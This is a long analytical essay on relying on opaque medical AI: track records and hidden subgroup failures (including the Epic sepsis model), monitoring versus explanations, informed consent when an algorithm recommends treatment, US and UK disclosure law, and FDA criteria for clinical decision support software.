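Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that reliability is more than a track record. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It had an AUC of 0.954, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case (here a criminal) above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. When they retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it hadn't just memorised the photographs.

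Durán says that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and their model wasn't connected to any science of either. So in addition to technical performance, he considers whether the system uses sound scientific concepts and whether other researchers have debated, tested and replicated its results.

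Someone with a stricter view of track records could reply that the test was inadequate. It showed that the network could sort those photographs, but the network might have failed on a larger and more varied set, as Durán himself suspects. Either way, the 0.954 figure was of little use to anyone who didn't know what the researchers had measured and on whom.

### Should an authority's judgement replace one's own?

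Deferring to a reliable system is much like deferring to an expert, and philosophers have long disagreed about how far such deference should go. Linda Zagzebski gives the most demanding answer. If I conscientiously judge that an authority is more likely than I am to reach the truth on some question, the authority's belief should replace my own reasons, not just be added to them. She calls this pre-emption, a term from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. For example, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the law against being in a hurry.

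Raz's argument for deferring to a more reliable adviser is partly arithmetical. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool reads 90 of 100 scans correctly and a doctor reads 80 correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 72 scans, only the tool on 18, only the doctor on 8, and neither on 2. If the doctor always follows the tool, she gets 90 right. If she goes with her own view in half of their disagreements, and picks those cases no better than chance, she gets 85 right, five fewer than if she had given her own view no weight.

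*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI systems, which may qualify as authorities if what counts is reliability rather than having beliefs. It points out that AI can improve its accuracy much faster than a human expert. This speed is also a drawback, because when a system changes every few months, its track record soon belongs to an earlier version.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects pre-emption. Her most damaging objection is that it leaves a person no way to notice when an authority goes wrong. If my pastor tells me that women are morally inferior to men, I find the claim outrageous because of what I already know about women and men, but pre-emption requires me to set that knowledge aside. Zagzebski replies that a patient whose doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour could stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that the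 patient could reach that conclusion only by comparing the advice with what he already knew, which is ordinary weighing of evidence.

Lackey also disputes the arithmetic, arguing that a person who follows an authority except when its advice is highly doubtful can do better than one who always follows it. If the doctor in the example above overrules the tool on 6 of the 8 scans where only she is right, and on 3 of the 18 where only the tool is right, she gets 93 right, compared with 90 if she always follows it. This works only if she mostly doubts the tool when it is wrong, and doctors in the trials often failed to spot its mistakes.

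*Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski, 2017) partly answers Lackey. It argues that pre-empted reasons are set aside only within the scope of the authority and still support other beliefs. So a doctor could set aside her own reading of the scan and still use her knowledge that this patient takes blood thinners, if that knowledge shows that the tool's record doesn't cover him. But the same observation can be evidence about both the patient and the tool, as when she sees an obvious bleed and the tool reports none. Here Lackey seems to be right, because a doctor who ignored what she saw would lose her best warning that the tool was wrong.

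The philosopher Hexsel defends a more limited version of pre-emption, under which people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a narrow range of cases. For AI advice, the practical question is then how wide that range should be, and a system's record on similar cases should help to answer it.

Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh and who can answer questions about it. In one example, an oncologist, Matilda, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, but she knows only the diagnosis, which a competent colleague gave her without any details. The diagnosis is right, and arguably she knows that he has cancer, but she can't answer his questions. An emergency doctor who reports a bleed only because an AI tool flagged it is in the same position. By studying the scan, the doctor could say where the blood is and how much there is, without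 needing to understand the model.

### A sepsis alarm that fell short of its figures

People are right to ask for a track record, but the record can mislead them, as the Epic sepsis model shows. Epic makes the software that holds patient records at a large share of US hospitals. Its model used those records to score each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before outsiders published much about its accuracy. Epic told hospitals that the model had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

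In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They looked at 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, and found an AUC of 0.63. These were the results at an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended:

| | Michigan Medicine |
|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
| Sepsis cases the model missed | 1,709 (67%) |
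| Stays that set off an alert | 18% |
| Alerts that were for real sepsis | 12% |
| Sepsis cases it flagged that had not received timely antibiotics | 183 (7%) |

A doctor who examined every flagged patient would have found sepsis in about one of every eight. Epic objected that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed the data the model uses and its definition of when sepsis begins, and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training seems sensible, but it means that no single published figure can show how well the new version works at every hospital.

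A later Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2024, found another problem with the original version. Its AUC was 0.62 when they counted every prediction made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but fell to about the level of chance when they counted only predictions made before clinicians had begun testing or treating for it. The model had apparently been picking up signs that doctors were already worried. An accuracy figure can be correct and still measure the wrong thing, since a hospital buys an alarm to learn something its doctors don't yet suspect.

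Defenders of relying on track records can fairly say that testing exposed the failure, and that Michigan's researchers didn't need to know how the model worked internally to find it. A developer's unreplicated figures were also weak evidence by the standards of computational reliabilism. But those figures were what most hospitals had when they switched the model on. The principle "Trust systems that have been shown to work" gives little guidance to someone who can't tell who tested a system or where.

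### How an average hides a group

Even an honestly reported, independently measured success rate can mislead the person who relies on it, because it is an average. For example, a system could be right in 95% of 1,000 cases but still handle one group badly, and that group could make up a tenth of the patients.

| | Patients | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients | 900 | 880 | 20 | 97.8% |
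| The hidden group | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The group makes up 10% of the patients but suffers 60% of the mistakes. A doctor who knows only the overall accuracy rate of 95% will expect a one-in-twenty chance of error for every patient, but the chance is nearly one in three for patients in the group and about one in 45 for the rest.

The average also changes when the system moves. At a hospital where half the patients belong to the group, the same software with the same strengths and weaknesses is right only 84% of the time. Something like this may have happened to IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatment. Durán describes it as reliable only locally, because in South Korea and Denmark just a fraction of its outputs came close to the local clinicians' judgement. (Agreement with local doctors isn't quite the same thing as being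 right.)

A small trial could easily miss the problem. Of 200 patients, about 20 would belong to the group, and 14 of those would get a correct answer. With so few people, that result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 46% to 88%. Researchers would also have to think of examining the group separately, which they might not do if its members share a type of scanner or a drug they take.

A person who relies on a track record without understanding the model still has to understand three things about the record. The first is which patients the testers included and what they counted as a correct answer. An emergency doctor would want to know whether the tool was tested in emergency departments or on scans that a specialist had already picked out as suitable.

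She must also judge whether her patient belongs to that population. The explainability review argues that a clinician can compare a patient with the people in a black box's data as she would with the participants in a drug trial. That seems right for age and sex. The comparison is harder when nobody recorded the feature that matters, and also because every patient belongs to many groups at once.

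Finally, she needs to know the signs that the tool may be failing. She might have reason to set the score aside if the image is blurred, the patient has had a recent operation on the skull, the software has been updated since the trial, or the tool has flagged a run of patients who turned out to be well. She needs more than a figure such as "95% accurate" for all this, but she doesn't need to know how the network turns pixels into a number.

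### Catching the failures

Supporters of explanations say that doctors need to see why a system gave its answer, since otherwise they will discover its weaknesses, such as a hidden group of patients it fails, only when patients are injured. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve a user's working knowledge of a black-box system and make the doctor and system more accurate together.

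Their best example is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, and in the data they were, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who could safely go home would have put patients with asthma in serious danger. Ordinary accuracy testing wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the predictions were correct. Rich Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model whose workings they could read, so they could correct what it had learned about asthma.

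London replies that the network correctly predicted what happens to patients under standard care, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs care, which nobody had tested it for. A trial comparing such decisions with usual practice would have exposed the danger. This is a good reply, but the trial might have exposed it through the deaths of people with asthma, whereas someone who could read the model would have spotted the pattern beforehand.

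There is a stronger case for using monitoring than explanations to catch failures during everyday use. Monitoring doesn't depend on a tired doctor noticing something odd on a screen, and it can detect problems that no explanation would show. If a hospital tracked the hidden group separately, it would see about 6 mistakes in the first 20 patients. A system that was right 95% of the time would make at least that many mistakes in only about 1 in 3,000 runs of 20 patients. If the hospital did ten scans a day, one of them from this group, it would have this evidence in under three weeks.

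However, that calculation assumes that the hospital learns how each patient fared, and it often doesn't when a patient with a missed bleed goes home. It also assumes that somebody chose to track this group. A hospital that watched only the overall figure would see the promised 95% every month and have no reason to investigate.

Explanations seem most useful here, as a source of suspicions for the people who do the monitoring. According to STAT, the original sepsis model's inputs included whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Anyone who saw that in a list of inputs could have guessed that some alerts would come too late to help, and designed a test to find out. An analyst with a month and a thousand cases can check whether a suspicious explanation means anything, which a doctor with one patient and ten minutes usually can't. Gerdes, in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, similarly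 proposes combining testing to the standard of clinical trials with useful but incomplete explanations.

A doctor who accepts a well-monitored tool's prediction still has to decide how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that reliably detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, to be safe. Others would think it safer to wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and many of the babies would never have fallen ill. Both groups can trust the same score, but the algorithm's track record doesn't settle which risk to take.

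## A patient's consent to treatment that an opaque system recommends

In a hypothetical case from Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer's *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (2024), Alice has advanced cancer and only months to live. She wants to be there when her granddaughter is born in about six months. Her doctor, Bob, would have suggested chemotherapy, but an algorithm he uses recommends palliative care, which relieves symptoms without attacking the cancer. Bob can't tell her why, but he recommends palliative care too, explaining that the algorithm's recommendations lead to better results, on average, than doctors' unaided judgement.

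Bob also tells Alice that the algorithm is meant to give patients as many quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) as possible. A QALY is a year of life multiplied by a number for how good that year is, where 1 means full health and 0 means death. Suppose, to use invented figures, that chemotherapy would give Alice eight months at a quality of 0.4, and palliative care would give her five months at 0.7. Chemotherapy then comes to 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 quality-adjusted months, and palliative care to 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. The algorithm would therefore recommend palliative care, even though Alice would then die a month before the birth.

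The algorithm has made no mistake in this example, so she would have had no warning even if she had known that it had always maximised QALYs. Whether her agreement would count as informed consent depends on what Bob must tell her and what she must understand.

### What makes consent valid

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp gave the standard account in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). Its four main conditions are competence, disclosure, understanding and voluntariness. When these are met, the patient can authorise the treatment. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish this autonomous authorisation from consent that merely satisfies the rules of a hospital or court. A patient could sign a valid form without understanding what she was choosing, and a mature fifteen-year-old might understand everything but still be too young for her consent to be valid under the rules.

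Alice is probably competent to consent. *Consequences of unexplainable machine learning for the notions of a trusted doctor* (Klincewicz and Frank, 2019) lists the four abilities that doctors look for: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating one's situation and reasoning about the options. A doctor can check a patient's understanding by asking, "Why do you think your doctor has recommended this treatment?" The question is awkward here because the best answer Bob himself could give is that an algorithm recommended it and the algorithm is usually right.

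Her decision also seems voluntary. Bob's remark about the algorithm's results may sway her, but giving someone honest evidence is different from controlling her. Her decision would seem less voluntary if he had kept quiet about chemotherapy to get her to follow the algorithm.

### What courts require doctors to disclose

American courts have used two tests of what a doctor must disclose. Under the older one, which the Kansas Supreme Court set out in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), doctors must tell patients what a reasonable doctor would tell them in similar circumstances. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC set out the other in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a case about a young man whose surgeon hadn't warned him that a back operation could paralyse him. The court held that the patient's needs should determine what the doctor must disclose. A risk is material, and the doctor must disclose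 it, if a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance to the risk" when deciding about the treatment. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) reports that US states are about evenly divided between the two tests.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-centred test in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention the risk because she thought most women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, leaving the boy with severe disabilities. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient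 would.

Alice has told Bob about her granddaughter, so he knows that living another six months matters enormously to her. Under *Montgomery*, and very probably under *Canterbury*, he has to discuss how each treatment affects her chance of doing so. Telling her that palliative care scores higher on quality-adjusted life-years wouldn't be enough. The judges in *Montgomery* also warned that a doctor doesn't fulfil his duty by bombarding a patient with technical information she can't reasonably be expected to grasp, so giving Alice a printout of the algorithm's inputs wouldn't be enough either.

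A doctor also has to describe the reasonable alternatives. In *McCulloch v. Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors use their professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion would support their decision. This could matter a great deal if doctors start using algorithms to list the options. Bob mentioned chemotherapy to Alice, but if he had concluded from the algorithm's output that it wasn't a reasonable option for her, and enough of his colleagues agreed, he could lawfully have left it out.

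### What Bob must say and what Alice must understand

On the standard account, doctors disclose information so that patients will understand it, and a patient's consent isn't valid without that understanding. Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich challenge this in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021). They start from studies which found that people in clinical trials often poorly understood the risks, or even the fact that the treatment was experimental. If the standard account is right, many of those people did not validly consent.

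Millum and Bromwich think disclosure and understanding protect against different failures. The duty to disclose exists to stop doctors from controlling a patient's choice by withholding relevant information. Understanding is necessary because a patient who doesn't know that she is giving permission, or for what, hasn't really given it. The understanding required is fairly modest. She has to know that someone is asking for her permission, that she can refuse and how, and what she would be agreeing to.

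On their view, Bob has to tell Alice that his own judgement favoured chemotherapy and that the algorithm aims at QALYs, because he could steer her by hiding either fact. But her consent could be valid even if she didn't understand what a QALY is, as long as she knew that she was agreeing to go without chemotherapy and that she could say no.

This seems a reasonable standard for whether Bob wrongs Alice by treating her as she asked, but it is a poor one for whether she has chosen well. Alice might give valid consent to palliative care and miss the birth because she never realised that the algorithm took no account of it. Bob should therefore try to help her understand more than the minimum, even if her consent is valid without it.

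In *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that fully specific consent is an illusion. People consent to something as it is described, and their consent doesn't automatically extend to other descriptions of it or to everything that follows from it. Alice may agree to "palliative care" without agreeing to "probably dying before June", even if choosing palliative care means that she will probably die before June. Since a doctor could always add another description or consequence, no amount of detail would make consent complete.

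O'Neill still thinks consent matters, mainly because it assures patients that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. For that, they need to control how much information they receive and be able to withdraw their consent. Bob could start with a short, honest account and let Alice ask for more. He should also tell her whether she could still switch to chemotherapy in two weeks, since changing her mind would help her little if chemotherapy would no longer work.

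Opaque systems cause trouble for this approach when the patient does ask for more. Klincewicz and Frank argue that a patient who asks why a prediction is so high or low, and gets no answer, can't give informed consent. That is too strong as a general rule, because "nobody knows" can be an honest answer, and patients accept it about some drugs. Their argument is more convincing for some questions than for others. Alice can still decide if Bob can't say how the algorithm weighted her blood count, but if he can't say whether chemotherapy would probably keep her alive for six months, she lacks the fact that matters most to her.

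### Must Bob mention the algorithm at all?

Bob told Alice about the algorithm, but Cohen concludes that existing US law would generally not hold a doctor liable for failing to mention it. A doctor's recommendation already draws on many sources, such as a half-remembered lecture, recent journal articles and how the last 30 patients fared. No court expects the doctor to list them, and most patients would find it odd if he did. Cohen thinks a court would probably treat an algorithm as one more of these sources.

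One objection is that patients would certainly want to know if their doctor had consulted an astrologer or a Magic 8-Ball. Cohen replies that such a doctor has no reason to believe the method works, whereas a doctor who uses a well-tested algorithm does, even if that doctor relies on other people's assessment of it. Most doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe and rely on the regulator's approval. This suggests requiring doctors to disclose their use of AI only when nobody has properly tested it, but Cohen points out that a government that wanted testing could require it directly.

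A comparison with *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a 1983 New Jersey case, is more favorable to Alice. A patient had asked for a particular urologist, but two of that doctor's colleagues operated instead. The court held that patients have a right to know who will operate on them. If an algorithm in effect makes the recommendation, Alice is getting advice from something other than the doctor she came to see. Cohen finds the comparison stronger the more automatically the doctor adopts the output, and Bob gave up his own view entirely. However, *Perna* concerned surgery, and courts have rarely applied consent law to how a doctor reaches a diagnosis or recommendation. Some states limit the duty to obtain informed consent to surgery and other invasive procedures.

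Cohen also compares undisclosed AI to undisclosed financial interests. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without telling him about plans to develop a cell line from it. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose interests unrelated to the patient's health that may affect their judgement. A hospital that bought Alice's algorithm because it recommends cheaper treatment would be in a somewhat similar position. That possibility matters here because palliative care may well cost less than chemotherapy.

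Cohen thinks a claim is more plausible when the system is opaque, has an outsized role in the decision or serves to cut costs, or when a doctor falsely denies using AI after a patient asks. At least two of these apply to Alice. But a US patient who sues must also show that the undisclosed risk came about and that she, or a prudent person in her position, would have chosen differently had she known. Alice has no claim if she would have accepted palliative care on Bob's word anyway.

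Researchers could find out what patients consider material by describing cases to them with and without the AI. Cohen guesses that patients would care a lot when the decision is important and the AI dominates it. But he doubts that such data could settle the law, partly because people's reactions depend on how familiar AI is, which depends on whether doctors mention it. Doctors disclose almost none of their other sources, so a special duty to disclose AI could also make AI look more dangerous than those sources.

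As of April 2025, US consent law did not explicitly require doctors to disclose their use of AI, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2025). Some states have since added duties by statute. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in effect since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to tell their patients and to review the records that the AI creates. Those purposes include recommendations on a diagnosis or course of treatment based on the patient's medical record. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, requires healthcare providers to disclose their use of AI by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

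California's Assembly Bill 3030, in effect since January 2025, is narrower. It applies when a clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it.

In Texas, Bob would have to tell Alice that he had used AI. The California law wouldn't cover a conversation in his office, but it could cover an automatic message that she received afterwards. Neither state's rule requires him to say what the algorithm maximises, how often it is wrong or that he had disagreed with it. "We use AI in your care" would probably satisfy the Texas rule, but it would give Alice very little information she could use.

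### Advice that the doctor can't explain

A much stricter position is that Bob shouldn't rely on an opaque recommendation even if he discloses everything he knows about it. On this view, a patient who receives a frightening diagnosis may refuse to believe it, and a doctor who can explain how he reached it has a better chance of persuading her to accept treatment. Understanding what is happening to her can also give her some dignity. When the side effects get bad, a doctor who knows why he chose the treatment can give her a reason to continue and can treat the side effects without undermining the treatment. A doctor who knows only that the computer recommended it can do none of this well.

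A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it works, but he knows which facts about the patient led to the prescription. He knows that her moods are unstable, and he can check whether the drug trials included people of her age. Defenders of opaque AI cite lithium in reply to their critics, but Bob doesn't know which facts about Alice led the system to recommend palliative care. It might have been her age, her kidneys or something in her notes that he would dismiss at once.

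The strict position allows two exceptions. A doctor may use an opaque system as a "co-pilot", as a writer uses a spellchecker, if he can confirm its suggestion independently. He may also use it, with the patient's consent, when the outlook is so bad that there is little to lose. The second exception fits Alice badly. Although she is dying, ordinary medicine still offers her two treatments that doctors know well, and she could lose the six months she cares about most. The first exception doesn't cover what Bob did, because his own judgement pointed to chemotherapy. He could have followed that judgement, or told Alice that he and the algorithm disagreed and let her decide.

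This position is right about what a good doctor can offer, but if the algorithm's advice is better than Bob's, patients whose doctors ignore it will do worse on average. A doctor's explanation can also be persuasive and wrong, as it was with radical mastectomy. And when the choice is between two established treatments, the first exception may cover most of what Bob needs, because he can check whether the published trials support palliative care for someone like Alice.

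The philosopher Samuel Director is more permissive. The University of Richmond's *Can AI Be Your Doctor — and Should It Be?* (2025) summarises his distinction between two kinds of consent. In first-order consent, the patient can learn the clinical reasoning behind the diagnosis and recommendation. In higher-order consent, she learns how reliable the AI is but may not learn how it reached its conclusion. Director argues that higher-order consent is compatible with black-box AI and morally worthwhile.

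Bob has already given Alice much of what higher-order consent calls for by telling her that the algorithm leads to better outcomes. But if the studies measured QALYs, they didn't measure the outcome she wanted. So he also has to tell her what the testers counted as success. He might say, "In the studies, patients who followed its advice had more good-quality time. Nobody looked at whether they were more likely to be alive after six months."

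Svensson (2023), in *Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?*, also defends consent to some opaque systems, but concentrates on how the doctor uses the AI. A patient should learn what role the AI played in the decision and in the assessment of her condition. Bob would therefore have to tell Alice that he favoured chemotherapy until he saw the output. This may be the most useful thing he could tell her about the algorithm, because she would learn that its advice differed from his initial judgement and that she might want a second opinion.

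Svensson would relax the usual demands for information only on certain conditions, in particular that the patient's decision stays voluntary. The argument draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which people are unfree if somebody has unchecked power over them, even if that person uses it kindly. Suppose Alice's insurer paid only for the treatment the algorithm ranked first. Bob could tell her all about the algorithm's role and she could sign the form, but unless she could pay for chemotherapy herself or appeal, she would have no real choice.

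Both proposals select certain facts about the AI. Another approach is to sort everything a doctor could tell a patient about the AI into four levels of explicability. The answers in the table are invented.

| Level | Question | What Bob might tell Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Did anyone use AI? | "I used a computer system to help me choose between treatments." |
| Intelligibility | How do such systems generally work? | "It found patterns in the records of earlier patients, and it can repeat mistakes in those records." |
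| Interpretability | How does this system work? | "It learned mostly from patients over 60. It uses your scans and blood tests, and I make the final recommendation." |
| Explainability | Why did it give this output? | "Your weak heart made it rank chemotherapy lower." |

Each level helps the doctor meet a different duty. Disclosure keeps him from deceiving the patient, the second level lets him warn her about the general risks of AI, and the third lets him point out risks to her or to groups she belongs to. The fourth prepares him to defend or challenge the recommendation. Bob can manage most of the first three with an opaque system, because he can find out what data it learned from and how well it did in tests without knowing how it combines its inputs. He can't reliably reach the fourth. Methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to make that possible, but their explanations may not accurately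 reflect how the system reached its recommendation.

The grading usefully separates requests that people often treat as one when they ask for "transparency". But Alice could receive all four answers without learning whether palliative care is right for her. Even the answer about her heart explains only the ranking, and she might gladly accept a risk to her heart for the chance to hold her granddaughter.

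### Whether the recommendation fits her values

Rosalind McDougall raised this problem in *Computer Knows Best?* (2019). A system that ranks treatments has to put some goals ahead of others, such as a longer life ahead of a more comfortable one. If doctors just pass the ranking on, the system's priorities can displace the patient's, and she may never learn that anyone made a value judgement. Muralidharan and colleagues describe a real example, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted chemotherapy regimens into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", although the regimens could differ in how they traded length of life against comfort.

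McDougall wants value-flexible AI, which would ask for the patient's preferences and rank the treatments accordingly. Muralidharan and colleagues think this would help but doubt that it could be enough. A questionnaire might have Alice weigh length of life against comfort, but it is unlikely to include a question about a birth in six months. A questionnaire that covered every such event would exhaust a sick person. Answers could also go out of date, since a patient might prefer comfort on Monday and then hear on Tuesday that her daughter is pregnant.

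Their own proposal begins with the claim that a medical decision should be justifiable to the patient. The decision should fit her values as well as the available options allow, and she should be able to see why it does. Good grounds for believing that it fits are not enough. They imagine a doctor who says, "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years," and recommends what is in fact the best treatment for her. She has every reason to believe him, but he has still taken over a decision that was hers. The same objection applies to consent based only on an algorithm's reliability, since the patient would again be trusting a recommendation without seeing why it fits her values.

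Bob wouldn't necessarily protect Alice by ignoring the algorithm, even though it maximises QALYs and she wants to live until the birth. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that palliative care might still suit her values. The algorithm may have ranked chemotherapy low because the side effects would be unusually severe for her, worse than she is willing to bear. Or perhaps even chemotherapy wouldn't keep her alive until the birth. Bob therefore can't tell whether to follow the recommendation just by knowing what the algorithm's designers wanted it to maximise.

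The paper argues that more transparency would give Alice the wrong information. It would show how the output depended on the inputs, while she needs to know why the treatment is or isn't right for her. An algorithm can reach a good recommendation in a way she would never accept, for example by giving no weight to family events. There may still be a sound argument for the same recommendation from premises she does accept, and that argument would justify it to her even though the algorithm never used it.

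They therefore describe a hypothetical "Justifiable AI", which would work like this:

1. The main system recommends a treatment, possibly by an opaque route.
2. A second system, probably a language model, writes one or more arguments for the recommendation and states which values each argument assumes.
3. The doctor checks the medical claims in the arguments.
4. The patient checks whether she shares the values.

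The second system might write that chemotherapy isn't the best option for Alice because it would extend her life by only six months and moderately reduce its quality. Bob confirms that this is medically plausible. Alice answers that she wants the six months and can tolerate moderate discomfort. They now know which part of the argument doesn't hold for her, and she chooses chemotherapy.

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly argues that patients care about how a treatment will affect their well-being and autonomy, not about how it produces those effects. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, a paper on Singapore, suggests that justifiability could be the test for AI tools that aren't explainable.

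This account comes closest to what Alice needs, but the proposed system has a serious weakness. Its arguments don't have to reflect the main system's actual reasons, and that could hurt her. Suppose the main system ranked chemotherapy low because patients with her test results tend to die within four months whatever treatment they get. The second system doesn't have this information and generates the argument about six months and moderate discomfort. The argument is plausible, and Bob finds nothing in the textbooks against it. Alice, who never learns of the pattern the main system found, rejects the argument for an excellent reason, chooses chemotherapy, and spends her last four months suffering from the side effects.

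Faithfulness still matters for the factual part of a justification, even if Muralidharan and colleagues are right that it doesn't matter for the part about values. They could reply that Bob is supposed to check the argument against the facts of the patient's case. But the most important claim is how long she would live with each treatment, and if Bob can work that out himself, he hardly needs the algorithm. If he can't, he has no way to check the claim.

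A simpler system might serve Alice better by forecasting the likely results of each treatment instead of ranking the treatments. It could estimate, for example, the chance of being alive in six months and the number of weeks with severe side effects. An opaque model could make the forecasts, provided somebody had tested them on patients like her. Bob could then say, "With chemotherapy, about 60 in 100 people in your situation live another six months, and most of them feel very ill for much of it. With palliative care it's about 35 in 100, and they are usually more comfortable." (These figures are invented too.) Alice could use the forecasts to decide without understanding the model.

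Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that restricting AI to medical facts would remove the problem, because systems that make value-laden recommendations already exist and doctors would still need to justify the facts. Someone would also have to choose which facts to forecast, and a system might omit the one a particular patient cares about. But a patient can notice a missing forecast more easily than a value judgement hidden in a ranking. She can ask about the birth, and Bob can tell her if the system has no forecast for it.

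To check Alice's understanding, Bob would do better to ask what she thinks will happen with each treatment, and why she prefers the one she has chosen, than to ask why he recommended it. If she says she chose palliative care because the computer thinks it will get her to the birth, he has to explain the treatments again.

### Problems that a patient's consent can't fix

Telling patients more about AI can also shift responsibility onto people who can't fulfil it. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) argues that consent serves a patient's autonomy, while other duties ensure that medical AI is safe, effective and fair. If a system is unsafe, ineffective or unfair, a patient's consent can't make up for it, because patients can't assess or correct those faults.

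An example that Cohen discusses supports them. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that many US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Since the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. The average doctor couldn't have known about this before the researchers found it, let alone explained to a patient what it meant for her care. Cohen thinks premarket review by a regulator is a more plausible way than consent law to deal with such faults.

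*AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) argues, more hopefully, that patients' consent can be valid without being perfectly informed when institutions protect their autonomy in other ways. For Alice, those protections might include an independent test of the algorithm on patients like her, a doctor who is free to overrule it, and a quick second opinion. They would matter more to her than a longer consent form, but someone would have to set them up before she became ill.

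## The American rule that clinicians must be able to review the basis of advice

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a developer to show that medical software is safe and effective only if the software counts as a medical device. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, whether it counts has depended partly on whether a professional can check its advice for herself. If Bob had been able to see why the algorithm recommended palliative care for Alice, the algorithm might have been exempt from FDA regulation.

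### Four criteria

The Cures Act exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The conditions are in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, the published text of the statute, and software has to meet all four:

1. The developer doesn't intend it to analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. The developer intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
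3. The developer intends it to support a health care professional, or give her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. The developer intends it to let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The emergency doctor's tool fails the first criterion because it analyzes a head scan, so it is a device however well its advice is explained. If Alice's algorithm had used only her notes and laboratory results, and had listed several treatments, it could have met the first three criteria, and whether it was a device would have depended on the fourth.

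The FDA's rules for devices apply to software that fails a criterion, so its maker may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. This is a sensible division of labour, because the law leaves the checking to the doctor when she can check the advice herself, and the FDA has authority to check the software when she can't. A hospital can still rely on a black box with an excellent track record, as London recommends, but its maker has to meet the FDA's requirements.

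### What the developer should tell the clinician

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency reads the criteria. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. It isn't binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways, but the FDA recommends that they supply four kinds of information:

1. What the software is for, which professionals should use it, and for which patients.
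2. Which medical information it needs as input, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be.
3. A plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it. This covers the general method (such as expert opinion, statistics or machine learning), the data, and the results of clinical studies, including groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies a lot.
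4. With each output, the relevant facts about this patient and anything unknown, such as a missing or unexpected test result.

The FDA expects this even if the software is complicated or its workings are a trade secret. It also wants developers to put the information that matters most to the decision first, to avoid overloading the reader.

Much of the list is evidence about the software's track record, which is close to what a doctor needs to know before relying on a black box. But the FDA also expects some explanation of the individual output. In one of its examples, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases suggests what to do after a mammogram. The algorithm fails the fourth criterion, partly because the doctor can't tell which variables most influenced the suggestion.

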